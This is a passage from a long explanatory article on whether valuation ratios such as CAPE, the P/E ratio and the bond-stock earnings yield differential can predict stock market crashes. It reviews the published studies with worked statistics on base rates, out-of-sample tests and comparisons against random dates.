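Here p₀ is 0.05 and p₁ is 0.15. The numbers 1.645 and 0.842 are the points on a standard bell curve that leave 5% and 20% of the area above them. The numerator is 0.359 + 0.301 = 0.659. Dividing by 0.10 gives 6.59, and squaring gives about 43 years with the signal on. If the signal is on one year in five, the test takes about 217 calendar years.

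Factories use the same method. In NIST's example, a manager needs to inspect 102 products to check whether the share that are defective has risen from 10% to 20%. A production line might make that many in an hour.

The formula assumes that the number of crashes follows a bell curve, which is a bad approximation for rare events. By NIST's rule of thumb, the expected number of events, N × p₀, should be at least 5. At 5% a year, that would take 100 years of data, and the expected number in 43 years is only about two.

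The binomial distribution avoids the problem because it gives the exact chance of each number of crashes. With 43 years of signals and no skill, five or more crashes would happen 6.2% of the time, above the 5% limit. The forecaster would therefore need six, but if the indicator really raised the risk to 15%, six or more would occur only 64% of the time. The shortest test that meets both requirements takes 52 years with the signal on. Over those 52 years, six or more crashes would happen 4.5% of the time by luck and 81% of the time with real skill.

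If the signal is on in one year out of five, collecting 52 signal years takes 260 calendar years, so a test that started with the first price data in 1792 would end in 2052.

A very strong indicator would be quicker to confirm. If the risk rose from 5% to 25%, confirming it would take 16 years with the signal on, or 80 calendar years, and three crashes in those 16 years would be enough. Defining a crash as a smaller fall helps less than one might expect, because the base rate rises along with the number of crashes. For 10% falls, distinguishing a yearly risk of 50% from one of 30% takes about 35 years with the signal on, or about 170 calendar years.

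These figures are on the low side because they are based on the assumptions that the forecaster knows the ordinary risk exactly and that each signal year is a separate case. But expensive markets tend to stay expensive, and a signal that stays on for five years and ends in one crash is closer to one case than to five.

### Old data and a market that survived

Going further back adds crashes to the sample, but only for indicators that can be calculated for those years. The survey researchers' option data, for instance, begin in 1996, so a forecaster who relies on similar data has about thirty years of history.

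The older market also differed from today's. Goetzmann and colleagues describe the early United States as an emerging market. The Federal Reserve was created in 1913, and federal limits on borrowing to buy shares began in 1934. If such changes altered the risk of a crash, adding old data can make an estimate more precise but less accurate.

Suppose the true rate today is 0.10 crashes a year, and the last century had 10 crashes while the century before had 20. The last century alone gives a 95% interval of 0.048 to 0.184. Both centuries together give 0.101 to 0.214, which is narrower but just misses the true rate. Goetzmann and colleagues found similar patterns after industry booms in 1871-1938 and in 1926-2024, which is some evidence that old data are still useful. A sensible approach is to calculate the base rate with and without the nineteenth century and see how much it changes.

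The US record also probably understates the risk of disaster and overstates the chance of recovery, and more years of US data cannot fix this bias. Economists study the US market so closely partly because it survived and grew into the largest in the world. Markets destroyed by revolutions or wars left shorter records and attract less attention.

The recovery figures depend most on which markets are in the sample. In the 2026 count, 154 months ended a three-year fall of at least 20%. Of these, 95 were followed by a full recovery within five years, and only three by a further 20% fall. Goetzmann and colleagues see little historical support for selling during a long decline, but say that data from pre-revolutionary Russia, or from eastern Europe before the Second World War, would probably lead to different conclusions.

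The 2015 study included such markets. Goetzmann took indexes for 18 countries that the League of Nations and later the United Nations had published at the time, and followed them forward from 1919. Tracing today's markets back would have left out the failures. The study entered a 99% loss where a government was known to have seized investors' shares. Seven of its 41 markets have such a loss: Russia, China, Poland, Hungary, Czechoslovakia, Romania and Egypt. Polish shares doubled in the three years to 1938 and lost 99% of their value the next year.

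Across all 41 markets, prices fell by at least half in about 2% of calendar years. The worst calendar year for US stocks between 1900 and 2014 was a 38% loss, and the other 20 countries with records for the whole period each had a year with a larger loss. The nine US halvings in the 2026 count happened over twelve-month periods that don't line up with calendar years. A market with a 2% yearly risk of halving would have about a 10% chance of getting through 115 years without one, so about two in 21 such markets would do so by luck alone.

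## Calculating valuation ratios, and what they say about long-run returns

To beat the base rate, a forecaster needs evidence that a crash is more likely in some years than in others. Valuation ratios are among the oldest indicators used for this. A ratio takes a few minutes to calculate, but its value depends heavily on which earnings are used.

### Three ratios from one set of figures

This example uses an invented index that stands at 2,000 at the end of year 10, when long-term government bonds yield 5.5%. The table shows its earnings per share, the consumer price level, and those earnings adjusted to year-10 prices.

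| Year | Earnings | Consumer prices | Earnings in year-10 money |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48.0 | 80 | 60 |
| 2 | 53.3 | 82 | 65 |
| 3 | 58.8 | 84 | 70 |
| 4 | 60.2 | 86 | 70 |
| 5 | 35.2 | 88 | 40 |
| 6 | 54.0 | 90 | 60 |
| 7 | 64.4 | 92 | 70 |
| 8 | 70.5 | 94 | 75 |
| 9 | 87.3 | 97 | 90 |
| 10 | 100.0 | 100 | 100 |

The trailing P/E uses only the latest year's earnings, so it is 2,000 / 100 = 20. The earnings yield is 100 / 2,000, or 5%, and the BSEYD is 5.5 − 5.0 = 0.5 percentage points.

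The CAPE calculation first converts each year's earnings into year-10 money, so year 1's earnings become 48 × 100 / 80 = 60. The ten converted figures add up to 700, so their average is 70, and the CAPE is 2,000 / 70 = 28.6. It is higher than the trailing P/E because earnings have grown, so the ten-year average is below the latest year's earnings.

Now suppose a recession hits in year 11. Earnings fall to 35, the index falls 30% to 1,400, consumer prices stay flat and the bond yield drops to 4%.

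| | End of year 10 | End of year 11 |
|---|---|---|
| Index | 2,000 | 1,400 |
| Trailing P/E | 20 | 40 |
| CAPE | 28.6 | 20.7 |
| BSEYD, one year's earnings | 0.5 points | 1.5 points |
| BSEYD, ten-year average earnings | 2.0 points | −0.8 points |

The share price fell 30%, but the trailing P/E doubled because earnings fell by a larger percentage. Anyone who treats a high trailing P/E as a warning would get that warning after the crash. The one-year BSEYD has the same defect. The CAPE fell because one bad year lowered its ten-year average of earnings only from 70 to 67.5.

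Campbell and Shiller (1988), in *Stock Prices, Earnings, and Expected Dividends*, add that a single year's earnings can be negative. The investment writers Benjamin Graham and David Dodd had already recommended averaging earnings over at least five years, and preferably seven to ten. Averaging also makes the ratio backward-looking. McKenna (2024), in *A Nobel winner's famous metric says stocks are way overpriced*, quotes a fund manager who objects that the CAPE uses historical earnings while the market is pricing future ones.

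A related ratio divides the market value of all listed shares by national output instead of earnings. Investors often call it the Buffett indicator, after Warren Buffett. If listed shares are worth $45 trillion and yearly output is $30 trillion, the ratio is 150%. Output falls much less than profits in a recession, so this ratio doesn't jump as the trailing P/E does. But it rises when private companies go public, or when profits take a larger share of output, even if no share's price has risen relative to its earnings.

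### Ten-year returns since 1871

Campbell and Shiller used yearly US data from 1871 to 1987. For each January they took the logarithm of average past earnings divided by the current price, which is roughly the inverse of CAPE. They then fitted a straight line relating that number to the inflation-adjusted return, including dividends, over the next one, three or ten years. The lower prices were relative to past earnings, the higher later returns tended to be.

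R² is the share of the variation in returns that such a line accounts for, from 0 to 1.

| Compared with the price | R², one-year returns | R², three-year returns | R², ten-year returns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last year's dividend | 0.039 | 0.110 | 0.266 |
| One year of earnings | 0.019 | 0.090 | 0.296 |
| Ten-year average earnings | 0.040 | 0.111 | 0.401 |
| Thirty-year average earnings | 0.067 | 0.195 | 0.566 |

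Valuation ratios that average earnings over thirty years fit long-run returns better than those that average over ten. Lleo and Ziemba cite Shiller's explanation that a ten-year average still moves with the business cycle, while a thirty-year average should not.

A forecast's typical error is √(1 − R²) times the error from guessing the average return. With an R² of 0.401, knowing the ten-year ratio therefore makes the typical error on a ten-year return only 23% smaller. For the one-year return, the error is only 2% smaller.

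### Why overlapping decades overstate the evidence

Ten-year average earnings are first available for 1881, so the data contain 97 starting years with a full decade of returns after them. But these decades overlap, and only ten of them can be chosen without overlap, or eight when earnings are averaged over thirty years. Campbell and Shiller corrected their significance tests for the overlap. Boudoukh, Israel and Richardson (2019) argue in *Long-Horizon Predictability* that the usual corrections don't go far enough, and that researchers have therefore found much more long-run predictability than the data support.

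The rise in R² with the horizon is also weaker evidence of predictability than it looks. Suppose returns are unpredictable, but by luck the one-year returns in some sample are slightly lower when the ratio is high. The ratio barely changes from year to year, so a ten-year regression adds up the same lucky effect about ten times. The predicted part of the return becomes about ten times as large, so its variance becomes about a hundred times as large. The variance of the actual return grows only about tenfold, because one year's return is nearly uncorrelated with the next. R² is the first variance divided by the second, so it also grows about tenfold.

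Boudoukh, Richardson and Whitelaw derive this result in *The Myth of Long-Horizon Predictability* and find the same pattern in real data. Campbell and Shiller's table fits it closely. Ten times their one-year R² of 0.040 is 0.40, and their ten-year R² is 0.401. For thirty-year earnings, ten times the one-year R² of 0.067 is 0.67, more than the ten-year R² of 0.566.

The strong ten-year figure therefore adds little evidence to the weak one-year figure. The relationship could still be real, since a real effect would also grow with the horizon. By Campbell and Shiller's own test, a one-year relationship as strong as theirs would turn up by chance 3.6% of the time.

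### The average has moved

Using a ratio as a warning requires some idea of its normal level. *Valuation Measure of the Stock Market using Stochastic Volatility and Stock Earnings* (2025) puts the CAPE's long-run median at 17 and its range at 5 to 45. But the normal level seems to have changed. *CAPE Is High* (2024), a CFA Institute blog post, puts the average at 14.1 from 1900 to 1989 and 26.6 since. The post tests every month from 1980 to 1999 as a possible break in the series, and the best candidate is August 1991.

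It also tests whether the CAPE still tends to fall back after rising. Before the break, a five-year rise tended to precede a five-year fall. Afterwards, this tendency was only a third as strong and no longer statistically significant. This suggests that reversion has weakened, but 1992 to 2024 contains only six separate five-year periods, too few to show that the CAPE has stopped reverting.

*CAPE Fear*, a 2018 article by the investment firm Research Affiliates in Advisor Perspectives, fitted regressions for 12 developed markets and found that a 1% higher CAPE went with a yearly return about 0.08 percentage points lower over the next decade. By that slope, a rise in the average CAPE from 14.1 to 26.6 should lower the yearly return by about five points. Yet *Estimating Long-Term Expected Returns* (Ma, Marshall and colleagues, 2024) reports that US shares returned an average of 12.3% a year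 from 1988 to 2020, against 10.7% from 1872 to 2020. Returns were higher partly because the ratio kept rising.

Research Affiliates reports that from 1996 to 2017 the CAPE was above 24, about one standard deviation above its long-run average, more than two-thirds of the time. Even if every crash came during those periods, the chance of a crash in them would be at most 1.5 times the base rate (1 / 0.667), so the signal can't be very informative. A forecaster can raise the threshold, but would then be using recent prices to define what counts as expensive.

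People who think the old average is obsolete give several reasons. Jeremy Siegel, a finance professor at Wharton, points to accounting rules that now force companies to write down assets that have lost value, which lowers reported earnings and raises the CAPE. Research Affiliates replies that operating earnings, which leave out many write-downs, have been only about 10% higher on average, and that anyone who uses them must also recalculate the historical average. This is a good reply, but the firm's chart shows the gap between operating and reported earnings widening after the 1990s, so a threshold based on reported earnings is somewhat too low for recent years.

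Siegel also argues that real earnings growth has risen from 0.68% a year before 1945 to 3.07% since, so the ten-year average now lags further behind current earnings. If earnings grew steadily at those rates, the average would be 3% and 12% below the latest year's earnings, respectively. That difference would raise the CAPE by about 11%, but the average CAPE has nearly doubled. Research Affiliates adds that earnings were depressed in 1945, which exaggerates the change in growth. Its trend lines give growth rates of 0.8% before 1945 and 1.8% since.

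Fortune's *CAPE Fear* (2019) reports that critics instead blamed the financial crisis, arguing that its collapsed profits were still in the ten-year average and made a CAPE of 29.7 look worse than it was. Those profits have since dropped out of the average, but the CAPE did not come down, and it passed 40 in November 2021.

People most often defend high prices by pointing to low interest rates, which Ziemba's measure takes into account. Research Affiliates answers that government bonds yielded about 2% in the 1950s, when the CAPE was between 10 and 20, and 2.3% in 2017, when it was 32. Bond yields and earnings yields tracked each other closely only from about 1965 to 1999. Even when low rates justify a high CAPE, it still points to low returns.

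Interest rates matter a great deal for a warning threshold, though. A fixed CAPE threshold ignores them, and a fixed BSEYD threshold depends on them too much. In September 1987, when bonds yielded 9.66%, a P/E of only 15 was enough to produce a three-point gap between bond and earnings yields. At a bond yield of 4%, the same gap requires a P/E of 100. The actual gap in September 1987, 4.14 points, would be impossible with bond yields below 4.14% unless companies as a whole lost money. Ziemba avoids part of this problem by comparing the gap with its recent values.

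Finally, the mix of companies in the index has changed. McKenna quotes a strategist who notes that railroads were once 30% of the market, while technology companies dominate today. Suppose 80% of an index's value is in companies with a P/E of 10 and 20% in companies with a P/E of 30. The index's P/E is 1 / (0.8/10 + 0.2/30), or 11.5. If the split becomes half and half, the P/E rises to 15, which would trigger a warning set at 14 even though neither group has become more expensive.

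The usual CAPE divides the price of an index's current members by the past earnings of whichever companies were in the index at the time. *CAPE Ratios and Long Term Returns*, a 2026 conference paper by Ma, Marshall and colleagues, instead compares each current member's price with that company's own past earnings. With this matched ratio and a different regression method, they report forecasts of long-run returns with less than half the squared error of forecasts based on the historical average. So the changing mix of companies seems to be a reason to fix the ratio rather than abandon it.

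### Forecasts made with only the data of the time

Campbell and Shiller fitted their line to the whole history at once, which no investor could have done. An out-of-sample test is stricter. The researcher fits the line on data up to, say, 1930, forecasts 1931, adds 1931 to the data, forecasts 1932, and so on. The rival forecast is simply the average return up to that date. Then

out-of-sample R² = 1 − (mean squared error using the ratio) / (mean squared error using the past average)

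If the ratio's mean squared error is 408 and the average's is 400, the result is −2%, and the investor would have done better to ignore the ratio.

Welch and Goyal (2007), in *A Comprehensive Look at The Empirical Performance of Equity Premium Prediction*, ran this test on the equity premium, the return on shares minus the short-term interest rate. These are their results for predicting next year's premium, using data up to 2005 and a small adjustment for sample size.

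| Ratio | R² on the full history | Out-of-sample R², forecasts from 20 years after the data begin | Out-of-sample R², forecasts from 1965 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dividends to price | 0.49% | −2.06% | −3.69% |
| One-year earnings to price | 1.08% | −1.78% | −1.10% |
| Ten-year earnings to price | 4.89% | +2.12% | −11.45% |
| Book value to market value | 3.20% | −1.72% | −12.71% |

Book value is the value of a company's assets minus its debts, as recorded in its accounts. The ten-year earnings ratio is the only ratio with a positive out-of-sample R², and that R² is no longer positive when the forecasts start in 1965. At a five-year horizon, its R² from 1965 was also negative, at −25.65%.

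Much of the forecasts' poor performance came in the 1980s and 1990s, when many models predicted low returns and shares did very well. Models based on the dividend ratio predicted that shares would do worse than short-term debt in every month from January 1992 onward. John Campbell and Samuel Thompson objected that no sensible investor would act on such a forecast, and proposed using zero whenever the forecast return above short-term debt was negative. When Welch and Goyal applied this rule to monthly forecasts, it replaced 52% of those based on the ten-year earnings ratio and raised their out-of-sample R² from −2.21% to −0.48%, which is still worse than forecasting with the past average. The rule raised the R² for the dividend ratio slightly above zero, to 0.17%, but not over the last thirty years.

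Other critics said that out-of-sample tests are too weak to detect a real but small effect. Welch and Goyal replied that if this were the problem, the models would forecast poorly early on, when there are few data, and better later, but the models they tested forecast better early on than later.

Goyal, Welch and Zafirov (2024) reached a similar conclusion in their update, *A Comprehensive 2022 Look at the Empirical Performance of Equity Premium Prediction*, which retested the 17 original variables and added 29 newer ones, with data to 2021. More than a third of the new variables no longer worked even on the full history, and half of the rest did poorly out-of-sample. A few still performed well, but the valuation ratios were not among them in an earlier version with data to 2020, Welch, Goyal and Zafirov's *A Comprehensive Look at the Empirical Performance of Equity Premium Prediction II*.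 For monthly forecasts, the out-of-sample R² was −1.24% for earnings to price, −0.12% for dividends to price and −1.35% for book to market. The estimated effect of the earnings ratio fell from 0.97 in the first half of the data to 0.04 in the second.

The results are better at longer horizons. Ma and colleagues (2024) forecast ten-year returns by adding the dividend yield, past dividend growth and a change in valuation predicted from a version of the CAPE that counts dividends as reinvested. The forecasts had an out-of-sample R² of 30.5% for 1891-2020 and 24.2% for 1988-2020, and were more accurate than those from the same method with the Buffett indicator. For twenty-year returns over the full period, the R² was 37.2%. This is the strongest evidence for the CAPE, but the model was the best of fifteen, and 1988-2020 contains only three non-overlapping ten-year periods.

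### Sixteen years and one year

Many practitioners now treat the CAPE only as a long-run guide. Talley Leger's *Shiller CAPE Ratio* (November 2026), another CFA Institute post, argued that valuations have limited power to predict returns over the next one to five years. With the CAPE at 40.3, Leger's model estimates that the S&P 500 will return 1.3% a year before inflation over the next sixteen years, which would turn $100 into $123. If consumer prices rise 2% a year, that $123 would buy about 10% less than $100 does today.

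An estimate like this depends on where the CAPE ends up. Suppose it starts at 40, average earnings grow 5% a year and dividends add 1.5%. If the CAPE falls to the old median of 17 over sixteen years, the return is about 1% a year. If it falls to 26.6, the average since 1990, the return is 3.9%, and if it stays at 40, the return is 6.5%. The estimate can therefore differ by as much as 5.5 points a year depending on whether the normal level has moved.

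A crash warning depends on when losses occur, but the same sixteen-year return can come from very different paths. Shares could return 1.3% every year. They could also halve in the first year and then gain 6.2% a year for fifteen years, or rise 5% a year for fourteen years and then lose a total of 38% over the last two. Each path turns $100 into about $123.

Returns are also noisier over short horizons. Suppose a high ratio cuts the expected return from 7% a year to 3%, and yearly returns have a standard deviation of 18%. In a single year, the expensive market still returns more than 7% about 41% of the time. Over sixteen years, good and bad years partly cancel, and the standard deviation of the average return falls to 18 / √16, or 4.5%. The expensive market then averages more than 7% a year only about 19% of the time.

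Advisor Perspectives' *Does High CAPE Predict Low Market Returns?* (2024) gives a recent example of how noisy one-year returns are. After adjusting the CAPE for its upward trend, the article finds that since 2003 even the most expensive group of starting dates was followed by an average gain of 7.7% over the next year. It notes that the average would have been higher without the Covid selloff of 2020. But a sample that starts in 2003 already leaves out the dot-com crash, and excluding another large fall would make even a high ratio look harmless.

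The same invented figures roughly show how much a high ratio could add to a crash forecast. If returns follow a bell curve, the chance of losing 20% or more in a calendar year is 6.7% when the expected return is 7%, and 10.1% when it is 3%. Both numbers are probably too low because extreme falls are more common in real returns than on a bell curve, and confirming the difference between them would take centuries of data.

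## Testing valuation as a crash signal

The most direct US test of whether valuation predicts crashes is Lleo and Ziemba's study of the S&P 500, which covers the P/E ratio and the bond-stock earnings yield differential (BSEYD). They concluded that both measures predict crashes, the BSEYD better than the P/E ratio. The measures' hit rates were high, but randomly chosen dates also had a high hit rate over the same years.

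### How the signal works

Lleo and Ziemba do not compare a ratio with a fixed level, such as a P/E of 20. Each day they take the ratio's average and standard deviation over the past 252 trading days, about a year. A signal occurs when

today's ratio > one-year average + k × one-year standard deviation

They use two values of k. The first is 1.645, which a value drawn from a standard bell curve exceeds 5% of the time. The second comes from Cantelli's inequality, which says that for a distribution of any shape, the chance of being at least k standard deviations above the average is at most 1 / (1 + k²). They set this upper bound at 25%, which gives k = √3, or 1.732. The two values are so close that switching between them never changed the number of signals by more than six, and usually changed it by one or two.

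Suppose the P/E has averaged 18 over the past year, with a standard deviation of 1. A reading of 20 gives a signal under either limit. If the P/E had instead averaged 35 with the same standard deviation, a reading of 36 would give no signal, although shares would be nearly twice as expensive as in the first case. The rule responds to recent rises in the ratio, so a market that becomes expensive and stays expensive stops giving signals within about a year.

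Even a small rise can trigger a signal. A ratio that climbs by the same amount every day always stands 1.72 standard deviations above its one-year average, whether it goes from 15 to 30 or from 15 to 15.5. That is enough for a signal under the first limit and just short of the second. Daily fluctuations in real ratios would usually hide the slower climb, but the rule still measures a rise against the ratio's own recent variation, regardless of its level.

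The usual argument for a valuation warning is that high prices have further to fall. That argument applies to a market at a steady P/E of 35, but such a market gives no signal, which limits what the test can show about the argument.

Lleo and Ziemba tested four measures: the P/E ratio, its logarithm, the BSEYD, and a logarithmic BSEYD (the logarithm of the ratio of the bond yield to the earnings yield). They calculated each using one year of earnings and a ten-year average, and tested both against each of the two limits. For the two bond measures, they also tried yields on top-rated corporate bonds instead of government bonds. This gives 24 versions, many of them near-duplicates. The corporate bond versions start only in 1983.

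When the indicator stays above its limit for days or weeks, only the first day counts as a signal, and the next signal must come more than 30 days later. A signal is a hit if a 10% drawdown follows within 504 trading days, even if the market had already peaked.

### The results against a coin flip

Each of the 24 versions gave between 16 and 51 signals. To judge the hit rates, Lleo and Ziemba assumed that an uninformed signal would be right half the time. They used a likelihood ratio, which compares how well two hit rates explain the same record.

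For example, their best version had 29 hits from 37 signals, or 78%. The probability of that exact sequence of hits and misses is p²⁹ × (1 − p)⁸, where p is the true hit rate. This probability is about 560 times larger when p is 78% than when p is 50%. Twice the natural logarithm of 560 is 12.7, far above 3.84, the usual cutoff for a 5% significance level.

The cutoff is only approximate when there are few signals, so they also simulated 10,000 sets of 37 coin flips. Only 0.05% of the sets had a more extreme result. The simulation accounts for the small number of signals, but it still assumes the 50% hit rate and that the signals are independent.

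| Version | Years | Signals | Hits | Hit rate | Reported p-value against 50% | Hit rate of random dates | Chance that random dates do as well |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BSEYD, ten-year earnings | 1964-2012 | 37 | 29 | 78% | 0.05% | 64% | 5% |
| Log P/E, ten-year earnings | 1964-2012 | 46 | 30 | 65% | 5.5% | 64% | 50% |
| BSEYD, ten-year earnings, corporate bonds | 1983-2012 | 16 | 12 | 75% | 4.1% | 48% | 3% |
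| BSEYD, one-year earnings, corporate bonds | 1983-2012 | 23 | 15 | 65% | 14% | 48% | 7% |

All four versions in the table use the 1.645 limit. Among the versions that cover the full period, the first had the lowest p-value and the second had the highest. The last had the highest p-value of all 24 versions, and that p-value should be higher than reported. A P/E version with the same record, 15 hits from 23 signals, has a reported p-value of 21%, which agrees with an exact calculation.

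To avoid choosing the most flattering version, Lleo and Ziemba also ranked each measure by its worst version. This is a sensible precaution, but the worst P/E version had a p-value of 5.00% and the worst log P/E version 5.48%, and from this small difference they concluded that the P/E ratio predicts crashes and its logarithm does not. Taking a logarithm never changes which of two P/E ratios is higher and only shifts the moving limit slightly, so the signals fall on somewhat different days.

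### How often random dates were right

The last two columns of the table use the hit rate of random dates as the benchmark instead of a coin flip. With 18 falls in 51 years, the base-rate formula gives 51% for a two-year window, so the 50% assumption looks about right here, but it would not carry over to other markets. In a market with one 10% fall a year, random dates would be hits 86% of the time, so an indicator with an 80% hit rate would do worse than random dates.

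Even for the US, the formula is only a rough guide. It allows for falls that come close together by chance, making their two-year windows overlap, but the real falls were more evenly spaced. Lleo and Ziemba list the date on which each fall reached 10%, so we can count the days the windows cover. Eighteen two-year windows would cover 36 years if none overlapped. With the overlaps, they cover about 31 of the 49 years from 1964 to 2012, or 64%.

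The best version's 29 hits out of 37 are only about six times as likely under its own hit rate as under a random hit rate of 64%, compared with 560 times for a random hit rate of 50%. At 64%, random dates would score at least 29 hits about 5% of the time. That would be mildly impressive for a single indicator fixed in advance, but this version is the best of the 16 that cover the full period.

The random rate also changed a lot over time. Lleo and Ziemba split their data at the end of 1981, leaving nine falls in each part.

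| | 1964-1981 | 1982-2012 |
|---|---|---|
| BSEYD, ten-year earnings | 18 hits from 19 signals (95%) | 11 from 18 (61%) |
| Simulated p-value against 50% | Below 0.01% | 48% |
| P/E, ten-year earnings | 15 from 16 (94%) | 18 from 35 (51%) |
| Simulated p-value against 50% | Below 0.01% | 87% |
| Average of the 16 full-period versions | 90% | 59% |
| Random dates | 88% | 50% |

The drop in accuracy puzzled them, and they suggested that the indicators might work better in turbulent markets than in long rises like that of 1982 to 2000. But the accuracy of random dates dropped even more, because the earlier period had nine falls in 18 years and the later one had nine in 31. The versions of the indicators beat random dates by about two percentage points on average in the earlier period, and by about nine or ten in the later period, when their record looked poor.

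The split also weakens the best version's result. More than half of its signals came in the earlier period, when almost any date was a hit. Random dates divided between the two periods in the same way would score about 26 hits, and 29 or more about 14% of the time. The BSEYD's more frequent signals in the riskier period could count as a skill, but the evidence for that skill comes from comparing just two periods.

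The test also wrongly treats every signal as independent. The 29 hits came before only 17 falls, and signals tied to the same fall are right or wrong together. All the probabilities in the table's last column are therefore too low.

Lleo and Ziemba also counted how many of the falls had a signal beforehand, and the best version caught 17 of 18. They had no benchmark for this number, but a rough one is how many falls random signals would catch. There were 37 signals in 49 years, or 0.76 a year. At that rate, a two-year window would contain at least one random signal 78% of the time, so random signals would catch about 14 of the 18 falls. They would catch 17 or more about 7% of the time. A P/E version with 51 signals caught all 18, which random signals would do about 9% of the time.

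The versions with the strongest results use corporate bond yields and ten-year earnings. Over 1983-2012, one was right on 12 of 16 signals and two others were each right on 17 of 24, compared with 48% for random dates. Signals on random dates would do this well only 2% or 3% of the time. But these are three of the eight versions that use corporate bond yields, and there were only nine falls to predict.

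### Japan and China

The BSEYD's most impressive record comes from Japan, where Ziemba and a colleague at Yamaichi Securities tested it in 1988-89. By Lleo and Ziemba's account, the indicator entered its danger zone 12 times between 1949 and 1989, and each time the index fell at least 10% within a year. They measured each fall from the index's level at the signal, so earlier losses did not count. Another eight falls came without a signal.

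With 20 falls in 40 years, a randomly chosen date would be followed by a fall within a year at most half the time. Twelve hits in a row would therefore happen by luck at most once in about 4,000 tries, which makes them much stronger evidence than anything in the US data. The idea also came from the US crash of 1987, so most of the Japanese history played no part in forming it.

The threshold is the weak point. Lleo and Ziemba say that their limits use only earlier data, but they also describe the Japanese signals as the times when the gap exceeded 4.23 percentage points, their upper limit for May 1990. If they applied that one cutoff to all forty years, their test of the 1950s used later data.

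The next signal came in real time, in late 1989, when the gap was in the danger zone. Ziemba sent the colleague to explain the result to Yamaichi's management, who took no notice. The Nikkei index peaked at the start of 1990. On 29 May the gap was still 4.88 points and the index was at 32,818. By 1 October the index had fallen a further 38%.

For China, Lleo and Ziemba (2017), in *A Tale of Two Indexes*, cut the test's horizon from two years to one. They also replaced the 50% assumption with the actual share of days that were followed by a 10% fall within a year. That share was 69.6% in Shanghai, which had 22 such falls between December 1990 and June 2016, and 58.5% in Shenzhen, the other main exchange.

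The Shanghai P/E ratio had 16 hits from 18 signals in one version and 17 from 19 in another. The p-value for 16 hits from 18 signals is about 5% when tested against a hit rate of 69.6%, compared with 0.04% against a hit rate of 50%. Two of the four P/E versions passed at the 5% level and the other two only at the 10% level. In Shenzhen, where the earnings data start in 2001, the ratio had seven or eight hits from eight or nine signals.

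Lleo and Ziemba had adopted the fairer comparison by 2017, and the P/E ratio still had a modest edge under it. Their results for the other indicators cover only 2006 to 2015 and are much weaker. In Shanghai no indicator gave more than five signals. The CAPE gave three, all hits, which they called significant. But random dates were right 71% of the time in those years, so three random dates would all be hits 36% of the time. One version of the BSEYD was right on two of its five signals. In Shenzhen nearly every indicator was right on all six or seven of its signals, but that is too few to prove much when random dates were right about two-thirds of the time.

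The Shanghai result counts against Ziemba's view that bond yields add useful information, because there the BSEYD did worse than the plain P/E. Lleo and Ziemba (2018), in *A Tale of Two Indexes*, a longer version of the same paper, compared the indicators in pairs and found no significant difference in accuracy. The US data don't settle the question either. The BSEYD was right on 29 of 37 signals and the P/E on 33 of 51, a gap that chance would produce about one time in six.

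The later version also counts 22 US falls between 1964 and 2014, while the earlier study counted 18 between 1962 and 2012. The S&P 500 did not fall 10% in 2013 or 2014, so the four extra falls must come from a different way of separating one fall from the next. Each extra fall would raise the hit rates of both random dates and the indicators.

Lleo and Ziemba left out the Buffett indicator because it cannot be calculated often enough. Their rule could never produce a signal from quarterly figures, however far share prices rose. A one-year window would hold only four readings, and the highest of four numbers can't be more than 1.5 standard deviations above their average. Both of the rule's thresholds are higher than that. Testing the indicator requires a longer window or a different rule.

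Investors may care more about returns than hit rates. Lleo and Ziemba cite an earlier study, co-written by Ziemba, of a strategy that held cash when the BSEYD was in its danger zone and shares otherwise. In five countries, over periods of 25 to 30 years ending in 2005, the strategy produced about twice the final wealth of holding shares throughout, a large advantage of 2.3% to 2.8% a year. However, avoiding a single 50% fall also doubles an investor's final wealth, so one or two well-timed exits in each country could account for the whole gain.

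### A crash probability from valuation

A signal rule loses information because it treats a ratio just over its limit the same as one far above it. *A Counterfactual Valuation of the Stock Index as a Predictor of Crashes* (Roberts, 2017) instead estimates the probability of a crash. It uses US data from 1871 to 2015 and measures how far share prices stood above a benchmark based on earnings. This tests the level of valuation directly, unlike the one-year moving average.

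The benchmark resembles the CAPE but allows the normal price-to-earnings ratio to change over time. Roberts first estimated the long-run relationship between the logarithms of the S&P index and earnings, and found that a 1% rise in earnings went with a rise of about 1.1% in prices. He then replaced current earnings with their ten-year average, lagged by three months because companies report late. The benchmark rises from about 15 times average earnings in 1920 to about 18 times in 2015. The indicator is the logarithm of the actual price minus that of the benchmark, so a gap of 0.4 means that prices are 49% above the benchmark.

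A crash here is a fall of at least 25% in the index over twelve months, measured in monthly average prices not adjusted for inflation. There were 11 separate crashes in 1881-2015, seven of them from 1920 on. The definition leaves out 1987 because the index was only 19.9% lower in August 1988 than in August 1987.

Roberts fed the gap into a logit model, a standard way of turning a number into a probability between 0 and 1. For 1920-2015 the fitted equation is

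probability that a crash starts this month = 1 / (1 + exp(5.837 − 3.495 × gap))

When prices equal the benchmark, the probability is 0.3% a month. It rises to 1.2% at a gap of 0.4 and to 4.6% at a gap of 0.8. The average month has a probability of about 0.7%. Price growth and volatility over the previous five years did not add significant predictive power beyond the gap.

On average, a crash started within a year 8% of the time. Roberts estimated the probability of a crash starting in the coming year at 55% just before the crash of 1929, 71% in December 1999 and 21% in mid-2007. The estimate for the mid-1960s was 18%, nearly as high as in 2007, but no crash of this size started until 1969.

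Valuation was more closely related to large crashes than to small ones. Across pairs of months, one in which a crash started and one in which none did, the model gave the crash month the higher probability 64% of the time when a crash was defined as a 15% fall, 75% for a 20% fall, and 84% for a 25% fall. Random guessing would give 50%. This pattern makes sense if small falls can happen at any valuation. It also suggests that 10% falls, which Lleo and Ziemba tried to predict, are poorly suited to testing the effect of valuation.

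These results all come from a model fitted to the whole period, crashes included. Roberts also ran an out-of-sample test, starting in January 1920 and re-estimating the model every month. He compared its forecasts with a baseline that always predicts the past crash rate, using the Brier score. This is the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 for a crash, 0 otherwise), so a lower score is better.

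| Forecast | 1920-2015 | 1920-1949 | 1950-1989 | 1990-2015 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Past crash rate | 0.0065 | 0.0064 | 0.0043 | 0.0103 |
| Gap from the benchmark | 0.0067 | 0.0060 | 0.0043 | 0.0114 |
| CAPE | 0.0080 | 0.0056 | 0.0044 | 0.0166 |

Over the whole period, a forecast based only on the past crash rate did about 3% better than the gap model and much better than the CAPE model. The gap model beat that forecast only before 1950. In 1990-2015, the gap model did 11% worse than the forecast and the CAPE model did 61% worse.

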